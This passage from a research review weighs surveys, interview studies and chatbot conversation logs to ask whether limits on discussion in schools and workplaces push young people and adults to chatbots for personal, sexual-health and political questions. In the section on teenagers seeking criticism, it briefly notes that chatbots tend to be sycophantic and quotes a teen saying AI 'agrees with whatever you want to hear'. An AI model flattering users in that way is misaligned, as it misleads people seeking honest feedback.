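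The 32% is also well above the 12% that McClain and colleagues found for emotional support, and the gap is wider among teenagers alone. By the same arithmetic, about 35% of those aged 13 to 15 and 44% of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or problems with AI. Growth in use over the six months between the surveys may explain some of the difference. But RAND's measure of a similar use rose by only about half in a year, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Discussing a personal problem covers more than getting emotional support, and Common Sense Media asked about every kind of AI, not just chatbots.

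The phrase "if given the choice" limits what the first-choice figures can show about withdrawal. A student might want to talk to a teacher about being gay, but have a teacher who avoids the subject and parents who disapprove. That student could truthfully name a trusted adult and still end up asking a chatbot. The 5% figure measures children's preferences, but the claim is mainly about children who can't get the help they would prefer.

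An earlier Common Sense Media survey, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, found a much higher figure. In that survey, 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Respondents were told that the survey was not about tools that just answer questions, according to slides by its co-author Robb. But 46% said they used companions as a tool or program, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, so many may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. A third used them for social interaction or relationships, and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Half did not trust the information or advice they got.

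### Sensitive subjects

Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse, asked about subjects closer to those that some state laws restrict. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,003 children aged 9 to 17, conducted from 12 November to 1 December 2025. The children came from panels that people volunteer to join, so the sample is less reliable than a random one, even after weighting to match the census. Thorn asked the 67% who had used a chatbot or companion whether they had ever used one for each of several purposes. Among these users, 31% had sought advice about romantic feelings or relationships, 26% had looked for information about puberty or sexual health, and 31% had asked for help with "something scary or confusing that happened to me", while 39% had not used one for any of the listed purposes.

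Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, gave the figures for romance and sexual health as shares of all minors. The correct shares are 21% and 18%, according to Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026).

The figure on sexual health comes closest to covering a subject that schools have dropped, since the Movement Advancement Project's count includes laws that apply to sex education. But most questions about puberty are sensitive rather than contested. They have factual answers, though a ten-year-old may be too embarrassed to ask a teacher.

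Young people were reluctant to confide in others even before legislators introduced the first of the recent school bills. In 2020, Thorn found that minors who had experienced a sexual interaction online were much more likely to block or report the other person than to tell a friend or trusted adult. Every survey since has found the same. In 2025, 15% of minors with such an experience had asked a chatbot or companion for advice afterwards, about twice the share among those who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online. Fear and shame could explain this regardless of what schools allow teachers to discuss. Thorn says the survey does not directly show why young people turn to AI.

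### LGBTQ+ young people

The survey with the most information on LGBTQ+ students provides evidence against the idea that limits on schools are sending teenagers to chatbots. If they were, LGBTQ+ students should be among the first to go, because teachers in states with restrictions differ most from teachers elsewhere on the subjects of gender identity and LGBTQ people.

The Rithm Project, which studies AI and young people's relationships, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a report published in March 2026, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. In *It's there when people aren't*, Hannah Groos, a youth fellow who worked on the survey, writes that 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents chose not to use AI at all because of their values, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. LGBTQ+ respondents also reported less dependence on AI, less emotional reliance on it and less "human displacement",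 meaning AI taking the place of people for any reason, although they were more likely to feel anxious and to feel they had no one to turn to. They were also more likely to hide their AI use.

A separate study by Surgo Health and two youth organisations supports part of this. It found that LGBTQ+ young people who use AI were more likely than others to be anxious, sceptical and infrequent users, because of stress and worries about safety and control. Thorn found that 66% of LGBTQ+ minors had ever used a chatbot, compared with 68% of other minors, but it surveyed only 80 LGBTQ+ minors and could have missed a fairly large difference.

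The lower reliance may partly be a result of the abstaining. Someone who never uses AI can't depend on it. Suppose 20% of AI users relied on it for emotional support in both groups, and everyone used AI except those who abstained on principle. The share relying on it would then be:

- LGBTQ+ respondents: 0.66 × 20% = 13.2%
- other respondents: 0.865 × 20% = 17.3%

LGBTQ+ respondents would appear four points less reliant, even though those who used AI relied on it as much as other users did. Groos does not say whether the survey's comparisons leave out people who don't use AI. If they include them, the averages could combine many respondents who refuse to use AI with a smaller group who confide in it privately, and the claim might still be true of the smaller group. The greater secrecy would fit this, but young people in general often keep their chatbot use secret. Hoodline's *SF Kids Ditch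 Adults For Chatbots, Turning AI Into Tutor And Confidant* (2026) reports that most adolescents and young adults who used chatbots for mental health advice did not tell their family or clinicians.

The same survey also shows that people who use AI in similar ways can differ in how much support they have offline. Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* reports that 18% of respondents relied on AI for emotional support, and the researchers divided them into two types. Most "social processors" always had someone to turn to offline, so they probably used AI in addition to talking to people. Only 7% of "private processors" always had someone, and private processors were more than twice as likely as social processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more. Young people who had nobody to ask because their school avoided a subject would probably fall into the private group,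 along with many who were isolated for other reasons. The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know?* still lists the conditions under which AI displaces human connection as an open question.

### Adults and politics

In *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, the polling firm Verasight reports asking 1,000 American adults, between 22 and 29 September 2025, how often they used large language models such as ChatGPT "to inform yourself about politics". A majority, 53%, said never. The other 47%, whom the title oddly describes as "few", included 24% who did so at least once a week (14% did so several times a week) and 23% who did so less often.

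Verasight's figure of 47% is probably too high. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026), an article about a Pew survey of adults, reports that chatbot use among Americans had reached 49% by the summer of 2026. If that is right, Verasight's figure would mean that nearly every chatbot user had already asked about politics the previous autumn, which is hard to believe. Verasight recruits some of its panel through online advertising aimed at particular groups, which may attract people who use AI more than average. The weekly figure of 24% makes more sense as an upper estimate.

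Sheera reports that young people use AI more than any other age group but are the most likely to expect it to harm society. Only 16% of all adults expect it to make society better.

The Verasight result is better evidence about news outlets than about workplaces or classrooms. Verasight's question does not separate looking something up from discussing it. Someone who asks a chatbot where a candidate stands on taxes might otherwise have read a newspaper or used a search engine, and may still argue about taxes with a colleague, perhaps with better information.

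### Asking AI before colleagues

Most surveys on whether workers now ask AI instead of one another were run by vendors, which often have a commercial interest in the results. MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, ran one of the largest, surveying more than 22,000 employees in ten regions of the world in June and July. FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of those who regularly used AI now took questions to a chatbot that they would previously have asked a colleague. Among workers, 59% asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before, and 48% said spontaneous conversations had become less frequent.

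MyIQ sells cognitive training, so it benefits if employers worry that staff are losing the habit of thinking together. The answers also depend on people's memories of how often they used to talk to colleagues, and the 74% figure covers only regular AI users. MyIQ acknowledges that its findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

The questions were about work in general, so most of the ones that moved to chatbots were probably about routine matters like spreadsheets and deadlines rather than contested subjects like abortion. The workers also did not say that their employers had put any subject off limits. If the results are right, workers took these questions to AI because it was convenient. This could still affect political discussion indirectly. Mutz and Mondak found that work brings people into conversation with those who disagree with them, and such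 conversations often start by chance. If colleagues have fewer reasons to talk, they will probably argue about politics less, even where the employer has no rule against it.

### Where the conversation would otherwise have happened

None of these surveys compares young people's chatbot use in places with and without restrictions on discussion. That comparison would be the most direct survey test of the claim, but it would need a large sample. The Pew survey's margin of error gives it roughly the precision of a simple random sample of 880 teenagers. Suppose half of them lived in states with restrictions, and about 19% in each group got news from chatbots. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be:

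1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 × (1/440 + 1/440)) ≈ 0.052

A survey of this size would probably miss an effect smaller than about five percentage points, such as the laws leading one teenager in 25 to start using chatbots for news. Comparing states would also leave out local restrictions, which RAND found were more strongly associated with teachers' caution than state laws were. Researchers would do better to match each teenager to a school and ask the teachers there which topics they avoid.

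Surveys would also need to ask about particular topics and choose carefully which alternative to AI to ask about. MyIQ asked workers whom they would have gone to with questions before they had AI. Their answers can show what chatbots replace, but not whether anyone's silence led people to use them. A student who asks a chatbot about immigration might say they would otherwise have asked an older sister. That student might never have raised the subject in class, even with a teacher willing to discuss it. To find displacement, a survey would have to ask whether the student would have raised the subject in class if the teacher had allowed it.

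## Interviews on why people ask AI instead of other people

Interviewers can ask about things most surveys leave out, such as whom people tried to talk to before they turned to a chatbot and what went wrong. Four studies from 2026 report answers to such questions. All four are about health, relationships or emotional support, so they cover contested topics mainly where participants talked about abortion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

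In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 adults in 17 countries online, 60 of them LGBTQ+. They asked about 15 situations, such as a clash of values with one's family or a question about the side effects of hormones. People who had used a chatbot in a situation wrote why they chose it "rather than another resource". The others said whether they would consider using one, so some of the reasons are hypothetical.

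For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who had asked a chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Half the participants lived in states that ban abortion, and four were non-binary.

The other two projects involved young people. *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on four focus groups with a total of 19 high school students, and on interviews with 11 others who used AI for emotional support. The 30 participants were aged 14 to 22. Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, carried out the research with a research centre at Harvard. Will Liem, a researcher joining Northwestern University's Teen Health Lab, interviews LGBTQ+ teenagers and takes his findings to an advisory council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ+ teenagers on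 a private Discord server. He described the work to Groos but did not say how many teenagers he had interviewed.

### Judgement, exposure and having no one to ask

Fear of judgment comes up in all four interview studies. One of Hobbs's participants, a lesbian living in a rural, religious area, had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary. The participant preferred "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to a local person who might be biased. Ten of Kaleva's 18 interviewees valued chatbots for being compassionate, nonjudgmental and private.

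This reason could easily apply to politics too. Another of Hobbs's participants worried that people would call their viewpoint "politically incorrect". A woman in Alabama told Kaleva and colleagues that chatbots seemed "less politically charged" than YouTube videos about reproductive health, where she ran into other people's political, moral and religious views. Someone with an unpopular opinion on immigration might prefer a chatbot for the same reasons, though neither study covered that.

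Some people fear what a listener will do with the information later. A young Black woman told Hopelab she was comfortable telling AI "literally anything", because it was not a person who could use her business against her. Another participant said "you can just delete a ChatGPT log". But 15 of Kaleva's 18 older interviewees believed the company would probably keep copies of whatever they deleted.

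Others had no suitable person to ask. One of Hobbs's participants was still in the closet when they asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning. A young adult in Hopelab's interviews was estranged from their family and had only friends their own age, so they asked chatbots for the advice they would have wanted from an adult.

Hopelab also recorded a case in which a conversation clearly moved from a person to a chatbot. A young adult had been telling a friend about problems with their partner. The friend then went through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about other people's conflicts. Out of respect for the friend, the young adult decided, "I'll just talk to a chatbot." This order of events matches what the displacement claim predicts, but the friend withdrew for private reasons and no institution was involved.

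Several other reasons have little to do with silence or fear. Hopelab's participants wanted instant replies, concrete advice and a listener who seemed to understand them, and many didn't want to burden their friends. That last reason was the most common one in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. All of Kaleva's interviewees mentioned convenience. People with these reasons might well use a chatbot even if every classroom and workplace were open to discussion.

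### Two teenagers who had somewhere else to go

Liem told Groos about two teenagers in detail. The first was a bisexual boy who was working out what it meant to be both bisexual and Muslim. He knew that asking people in his own community would cause a backlash, so he went to Reddit forums, where the answers were harsh and very negative about being queer and Muslim. He then asked ChatGPT the same questions and got basically the same answers, but the gentler tone let him take in a difficult reality he had been fighting. Liem concluded that teenagers sometimes want help accepting an answer more than a different answer.

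Reddit still allowed discussion of the subject, so the boy's move to AI isn't displacement in the strict sense. He censored himself at home, and he left Reddit because other users were hostile, which is hard for any school policy or state law to change. He also left a place where another bisexual Muslim might eventually have answered him.

The second teenager had plenty of people to talk to. She lived in a very progressive area, had a close group of friends, and went to a school where, as Liem remembered it, at least a third of students were openly queer. She had just started her first relationship with a girl, sensed some tension, and wanted to know how to be a better partner. Her friends told her she was doing everything right. She found this kind but useless because she wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT.

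Liem calls the friends' loyalty a form of "relational bias", his term for the prejudices and attachments of the people around someone that get in the way of the help that person needs. He contrasts it with "epistemic bias", which comes from training AI on data that don't represent all its users. The girl knew that ChatGPT had epistemic bias, but she still wanted her friends' view "and then an unbiased point of view". Liem's participants found a chatbot's bias easier to deal with than their friends' because they could reword the question or stop using the tool.

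Her case fits the claim poorly, since no one had stopped her from discussing anything. She also asked her friends first, so AI added to her conversations with people. A young woman in Hopelab's interviews did something similar. After arguments, she asked ChatGPT whether she was "in the wrong," because the people around her tended to take her side.

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so both may have been looking for criticism from a source unlikely to give it. Liem doesn't say what advice the girl received. A teenager in Hopelab's research saw the danger. She said that AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear" and asked why anyone who had that would talk to a person who might disagree.

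### How often laws and rules come up

People rarely give laws or school rules as reasons for choosing AI. None of the six reasons Hopelab lists is a law or a rule, and the young people it quotes mention friends, parents, partners and therapists, but no teachers. Liem's participants talked about conservative communities, religion and parents. Liem told his advisory council that teenagers turn to AI because other options feel unavailable, and one member agreed that the problem was a lack of healthcare, not that "teens love AI".

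Participants cite cost far more often than law as a reason for asking AI instead of other people. Nine of the 73 people in the study by Hobbs and colleagues mentioned affordability, and one explained that AI was free and that they would "rather an actual therapist in all cases". The researchers argue that legislation, including age checks and limits on minors' use of social media, makes it harder to join online communities anonymously, but they do not report that participants gave this as a reason.

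When people in these studies mention an institution, it has usually failed them rather than refused to discuss a subject. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026), a study of people who use a mental health chatbot called Ash, quotes one who had found most therapists unhelpful and some harmful. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, quotes someone who held back in therapy because the therapist might "judge or even report what I say". The fear of being reported may stem from a formal rule, since American therapists are legally required to report some disclosures, such as suspected child abuse. But that requirement protects people at risk and has nothing to do with divisive subjects.

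Similar motives appear in countries where American classroom laws don't apply. *AI chatbots as 'pocket doctors'*, a survey of young women in Lebanon, found that younger participants were more likely to ask AI about intimate health to save money, out of embarrassment or for fear of judgement. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), several users of a menstrual health chatbot valued its privacy because it let them discuss what their families kept them from talking about.

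Laws may still have an influence, because they can affect people who have never heard of them. If a teacher drops a lesson on gender identity because of a state law, a student in that class may notice only that there is no adult to ask, and would tell an interviewer that. Most teachers in states with restrictions didn't know about them when RAND asked, and students probably know less. Still, if schools' withdrawal were a main cause, some of these young people would probably mention a teacher who had avoided a question or changed the subject.

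### Asking about abortion where it is illegal

The law matters most in Kaleva's interviews, where it mainly discouraged people from using chatbots. Six of the nine participants in states with abortion bans said they avoided asking AI about abortion, mostly because of the legal risk, while two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five had asked or would ask and four would not. The reasons people gave are stronger evidence than these counts, because the groups are tiny and a gap of this size in this direction would appear by chance about one time in five even if the bans made no difference.

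Half of the 18 participants worried that the government could see or monitor sensitive conversations, and six recognised that it might subpoena them. A woman in Texas thought certain prompts could be flagged and an IP address would show where the person was. One in Tennessee, who had used ChatGPT to look up abortion laws, said people in states with bans should assume their data were "going straight to the authorities". A participant in Virginia avoided the subject in case of a future subpoena, even though abortion is legal there. Participants knew of no case where the government had demanded such records from an AI company, and were unsure how a company would respond.

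Some also suspected censorship. A woman in Washington state wondered whether ChatGPT was "not allowed to say certain things in different states", such as how to induce an abortion. She was guessing, and only testing the chatbots could show whether she was right. A woman in Ohio, who had asked a chatbot about bleeding during an abortion at home, said chatbots usually answered such questions by telling the user to see a professional.

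One participant in Tennessee said she had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage, "but I didn't because I didn't want to share that". She did not mention the law in that remark, but a record of questions about miscarriage could look incriminating in a state with an abortion ban. If she asked nobody else, the conversation never took place.

Abortion bans can make people afraid that their own questions will become evidence. Laws on classroom instruction restrict teachers, so a student at home who asks a chatbot about racism breaks no rule. Classroom laws should therefore deter people from using chatbots much less than abortion bans do, which limits the comparison. But people can have similar fears about other topics. One of Hobbs's participants, a transgender man who otherwise liked AI, wouldn't tell a chatbot about his gender or sexuality in case it was "hooked up to the government",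 even though he called the idea "conspiracy stuff".

### When people want a person

Many participants use AI for information or for a first attempt at a problem, then want to talk to someone who knows them. One of Liem's participants used ChatGPT to think about where they fitted on the aromantic and asexual spectrum, which covers people who feel little or no romantic or sexual attraction. They had found the labels assigned by online quizzes restrictive, but ChatGPT asked useful questions. They then discussed the possible labels with their partner and tried them out among friends over time. Liem told Groos that exploring an identity eventually requires "human witnessing", because friends can see a person change, while a chatbot has only what the user tells it.

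Others missed hearing from people who had been through the same thing. A woman in Texas told Kaleva that she would probably go to social media for menstrual health, "to hear somebody's actual experience". One of Liem's participants would miss "the personality of the internet", meaning the images and designs on an LGBTQ+ organisation's website that show visitors they belong.

Participants were also reluctant to use AI for intimate matters. Only 12% of Hobbs's LGBTQ+ respondents had used or would use it to prepare for a new sexual experience, while an average of 39% of respondents had used or would use it for the other relationship questions. Across all 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, with a 95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. This estimate fits the Rithm Project's finding of lower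 reliance.

Caroline Figueroa, who worked with Hopelab and Stanford on interviews with 48 people aged 14 to 22, found that some felt worse when they remembered they were talking to an AI. One teenager had thought, "This is really sad". A young woman suspected she would be more comfortable talking about her feelings if she couldn't "hide behind a robot". A participant quoted by Hopelab thought ChatGPT was more thorough than people but said that sometimes what matters is "being close to somebody for half an hour". When Liem asked his participants what they wished for, they all wanted a person they could trust rather than an app.

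### How recruitment shapes the answers

Interviews are a good way to learn how a conversation moves from one place to another. A survey could have recorded that the bisexual Muslim boy used ChatGPT for advice, but probably not that he had tried Reddit first, or that he got the same answer in both places. One such account shows that this kind of move happens, but not how common it is.

The way researchers find participants makes some paths to AI look common. Kaleva's team interviewed only people who had already used chatbots for sexual or reproductive health, and Hopelab chose its 11 individual interviewees because they used AI for support. In a commentary for Tech Policy Press, a doctor who interviews teenagers for Stanford and Hopelab writes that many describe AI as becoming the first place they take deeply personal questions. In Common Sense Media's survey, 5% of children would take their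 feelings to a chatbot first. Both findings can be true if interviewers mostly meet teenagers from that small group.

Political views can also affect who takes part in interviews and what they say. Fifteen of Kaleva's 18 interviewees agreed that abortion is healthcare, so people who oppose abortion and ask chatbots about it are barely represented. Liem's project began as a plan to build an AI tool with LGBTQ+ teenagers, but many of them turned against AI during 2025 because of its harm to the environment and workers. This may partly explain why they wanted a person instead of an app.

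Consent rules also affect which teenagers a study can reach. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 adolescents who had recently self-injured. Their university waived parental consent because many such teenagers have not told their parents, and those who have may already be getting care. The participants used digital tools, including ChatGPT, partly because of stigma and worry about disclosure. A study that required parental consent would have missed many of the teenagers with the most to hide, and the claim about safer outlets describes those teenagers best.

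Even willing participants may misjudge how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 people's chatbot histories with what those people believed about their use. Participants underestimated how often they had asked AI for judgements and decisions on personal questions, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the record.

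## Records of real conversations with chatbots

Records of conversations contain what people typed, so they don't depend on memory or on what someone will admit to an interviewer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Chatbot companies hold far more, but they publish only totals. Both sources show how often people bring politics to a chatbot, but not what else those people did that day.

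### How researchers classify conversations

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and searching them for political words works badly. When Zu tried this, a word list matched 6.9% of conversations, but only about a quarter of those were political by a more careful method. The list also missed more than half of the conversations that the careful method counted as political.

The more careful method uses language models to classify each message against a written definition. In Zu's study, a cheap model first filtered out messages with no plausible political content. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then independently labelled each remaining message as political or not, and assigned it the best-fitting topic from a list of twelve and purpose from a list of eight. If the user had stated a view, the models also scored how far left or right it was and how hostile it sounded.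 The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's as a check. Zu gave the models only the users' side of each conversation, to measure what people ask for.

This study counts a message as political if it concerns real public power or the business of government. That covers elections, war, taxes and courts, but also uncontested matters such as help with an official form. In one of Zu's examples, a user asks how to transfer social insurance when the online system won't allow it. The definition can also exclude contested topics. A teenager who asks whether they might be transgender isn't asking about government, so the models would probably not count the conversation as political, even though gender identity is the subject on which American teachers in restricted states hold back most.

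Zu checked the labels against human coding of 3,000 messages. The coders agreed with the model's label for 1,188 of the 1,543 messages it had labelled political, a precision of 0.77. The model identified 1,188 of the 1,287 messages that the coders considered political, a recall of 0.92. The coders and the model assigned the same purpose to only 64% of political messages, so the shares for each purpose are rough.

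The recall figure is probably too high, because Zu's test contained a far larger share of political messages than the collections do. Coders checked 810 messages that the first model had set aside and judged about nine of them, or 1.1%, to be political. The first model set aside the great majority of all messages, so if that rate holds throughout, the study could have missed roughly one political message for every three it found. The published shares could therefore be too low as well as too high.

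### What people asked

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered WildChat, the largest of the three collections, by giving people free access to ChatGPT on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, if they agreed to have their conversations published. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site where people compare chatbots. ShareChat consists of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude made public through share links.

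| Collection | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user stated a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

The overall share is 3.9%. ShareChat's figure is much higher, probably because the collection includes only conversations that people chose to show others.

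Across the three collections, users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages. They asked for help with writing in 13.0% and asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%. Another 9.4% contained opinion or argument. In WildChat, users stated a political view of their own in 8,602 conversations, or about one in 370.

Judging by those figures, people mostly use chatbots to look up political information and seldom to argue about politics. The difference is less clear than the percentages suggest, because a person can work through a contested topic entirely by asking questions, as the bisexual Muslim boy in Liem's interviews did. Some messages are also hard to classify. One that Zu gives as an example of seeking information includes the remark that French expulsion orders are "almost never enforced", which could easily be the start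 of an argument about immigration.

Zu also found that longer conversations were more often political. In WildChat, the share rose from 2.6% of conversations with one user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. But a conversation counts as political if any message in it does, so longer ones have more chances to qualify. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, 25% of eleven-message conversations would count. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how people use chatbots, though Zu reads it as a sign that politics comes up when people work through a problem over several messages.

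### Before and after the 2024 election call

The Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024. People had known the election date for years but not the result, so Zu treated the announcement as the event and looked for a sudden change in WildChat conversations. The method fits one trend line to the conversations before the announcement and another to those after it, then measures the jump between the lines at the time of the announcement. Conversations outside the United States serve as a comparison, since a change in the chatbot or in the mix of news worldwide would probably affect them too.

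The share of American conversations that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 in other countries. Among American political conversations, the proportion in which users stated a view rose by 8.5 points, and the proportion with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Neither proportion changed detectably in other countries. Americans also stated more views in political conversations about subjects other than the election, so the election result seems to have made them more opinionated in general.

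The change in how people talked is better established than the change in how often they talked about politics. Using Claude's labels instead of GPT's and a fixed 28-day window, the rise in stated views was 9.2 points, slightly more than before, but the rise in political share fell from 3.7 points to 0.24. Counting only messages that both models labelled political gave a rise of 4.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with 0.24 because Claude's count includes all of those messages. The rise in stated views was nearly as large when Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, probably because people were already reacting to the overnight returns.

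The test bears on the displacement claim because it shows that political use of chatbots can rise sharply even when people have not lost any place to discuss politics with each other. Americans were presumably also arguing about the result at home, at work and online that week.

### Free and unfree countries

The finding closest to evidence of displacement comes from comparing countries. WildChat includes each user's approximate location, and Zu grouped countries by political system, internet openness, media freedom and whether people can easily use OpenAI's services. The table gives the share of conversations that were political for each group.

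| Grouping | Most open | In between | Most restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political system | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Internet | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Media | 3.6% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI access | 3.2% | – | 4.1% |

Governments that censor newspapers and punish dissent restrict discussion between people far more than any American state legislature does. If such restrictions send people to chatbots, the effect should appear in those countries first. Politics did make up a larger share of ChatGPT conversations in unfree countries than in free ones, but only by 0.9 percentage points.

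One of Zu's three explanations is substitution, in which people ask a chatbot because political information is scarce, costly, censored or distrusted. This fits the finding that people sought information in 62.1% of political conversations in unfree countries, compared with 54.7% in free ones. If substitution explains the gap, chatbots are mostly displacing reading the news rather than discussing it.

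Another explanation is that people in different places need different things from a chatbot. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest political share of any region, at 5.8%. Nearly 70% of political messages there were requests for information, and about half of political conversations concerned policy or government services. Diplomacy and war came up more in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where a nearby war would lead people to ask about war under any kind of government.

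The last problem is selection. Where chatbots are hard to access, their users may be unusually interested in politics, good with technology or fluent in several languages. Where chatbots are common, people also use them for recipes and homework, so politics makes up a smaller share of conversations. WildChat is especially prone to this problem because it offered free access without an account, which would attract users from places where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues report that, by May 2024, 15.6% of the conversations came from Russia and 10.0% from China.

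The country averages alone can't separate these explanations, and the media row fits none of them neatly, since the political share is lowest in the middle group. One very large country might account for much of the pattern. The United States supplies more WildChat conversations than any other country, and only 2.3% of North American conversations were political. If Americans supplied half of the free group's conversations, the average for the other free countries would be:

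(3.1 − 0.5 × 2.3) / 0.5 = 3.9%

By Zhao and colleagues' count, Americans supplied between a third and three-fifths of the free group's conversations. That would put the figure for the other free countries between 3.5% and 4.3%, close to the 4.0% in unfree countries. Much of the gap between free and unfree countries may therefore come from Americans using chatbots for many other things.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following the same people over time. If substitution contributes to the gap, someone who already uses a chatbot should ask it more about politics after their government blocks a news site, and the extra questions should be about subjects the government censors. If selection explains the whole gap, that person's habits shouldn't change, and the gap should shrink when researchers compare users with similar education and interest in politics. Comparing one kind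 of question across countries, such as requests to explain a new law, would show how much of the gap comes from different needs.

WildChat can't support most of this. Its scrambled internet addresses could link some conversations by the same user, but addresses change, and nobody asked users about their education or interests. Zu recommends linking users' conversation histories, with their consent, to surveys they complete.

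### What labelling errors do to a gap this small

WildChat is large enough for chance to play little part in a gap of 0.9 points, but labelling errors could create or hide one. Precision was 0.73 for WildChat, slightly lower than for the three collections together. If the model made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the true shares would be about 2.3% in free countries and 2.9% in unfree ones. The gap would shrink but survive. If it mislabelled more messages from unfree countries, the gap could disappear:

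- free countries: 3.1% × 0.80 = 2.5%
- unfree countries: 4.0% × 0.62 = 2.5%

A difference in precision that large would be surprising, but Zu doesn't report precision by country, and the model may be less reliable in some languages than in others. These numbers may also overstate the room for error, since many of the mistakes came from messages that the model had flagged as doubtful. Coders agreed with 90% of the political labels that the model gave without a flag, so precision would be higher in WildChat as a whole than in the test if doubtful messages are rarer there.

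WildChat could also understate the gap, because users had to agree to the release of their conversations before they could type anything. People under repressive governments have the most reason to keep politics out of a conversation that strangers may read, so their private use could be more political than the records suggest. Similarly, most of Kaleva's interviewees in states with abortion bans avoided asking AI about abortion. WildChat also contains only conversations with OpenAI's models, so it can't show what people ask chatbots that their makers have to censor.

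Even if the gap is real, the finding would not easily apply to American schools. Someone in a country with a censored press may have no other way to find out what happened at a protest. A student in Florida whose teacher avoids a subject loses a class discussion but can still read about the subject almost anywhere.

### Politics in Claude conversations

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Clio* (2024) describes how the company studies its users' conversations without employees reading them. AI models summarise each conversation and group similar ones, and the company looks at the totals.

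*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, uses totals that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics and public records were the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, so few people seem to be asking Claude how to vote.

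Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and Anthropic had enough political conversations from eight of them to publish figures for both April and May. Politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% of conversations in those eight states between the two months, and barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimates that the primaries raised the share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small sample, so Free Systems ran the same comparison on 210 topics, and only two rose more in the primary states than politics did. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches about primaries had already increased in those states in April.

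A similar comparison could test displacement directly by looking at a new classroom law instead of a primary, but the public data are too coarse. Anthropic withholds figures based on few conversations, which excluded three of the eleven primary states. A subject such as racism in American history would involve fewer conversations than politics as a whole, so more states would be missing.

### Why 0.5% and 3.9% can both be right

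Anthropic classifies each conversation by its main topic, whereas Zu counts a conversation as political if it contains at least one political message. If someone spends ten messages on a job application and then asks whether Congress is likely to raise the minimum wage, Zu would count the conversation as political, and Anthropic would probably file it under job applications.

The politics categories differ too. Zu's includes taxes, war and dealings with government agencies. Anthropic has separate topics for several of these, and taxes alone made up 0.34% of conversations in April. Anthropic's total also combines ordinary chats with those in Cowork, a product for handing tasks to Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The added office work lowers the share of conversations about politics.

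The users and dates also differ. The conversations in Zu's data come from around the world between 2023 and 2025, and the 3.9% includes conversations people chose to share. The fairest comparison with Claude's 0.5% is the 2.3% for North American users of WildChat, and the differences in counting could plausibly explain much of the remaining gap.

There is no clear sign that the share is growing. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at under 0.5% of use that year, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. That count covered only elections and included business customers around the world, so it can't serve as a baseline for the 2026 figure.

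OpenAI has many more users than Anthropic but does not publish the share of messages that are political. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which the company updated in October 2026, covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It shows how many messages ask for something, request a task or express a view, and sorts them into subjects such as writing and technical help. In the classification guide published with an earlier release, a question about conflicts in the Middle East falls under "specific info", along with questions about song lyrics, and a request for an argument about the national debt falls under writing. People outside the company therefore cannot count the political messages in the data.

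### A small share of a very large total

These figures could mean that politics is too small a share of chatbot use for AI to have become a default place to discuss it. Even at the 0.7% of Claude conversations that Free Systems forecasts for the November 2026 midterms, politics would be only about as common as booking and scheduling.

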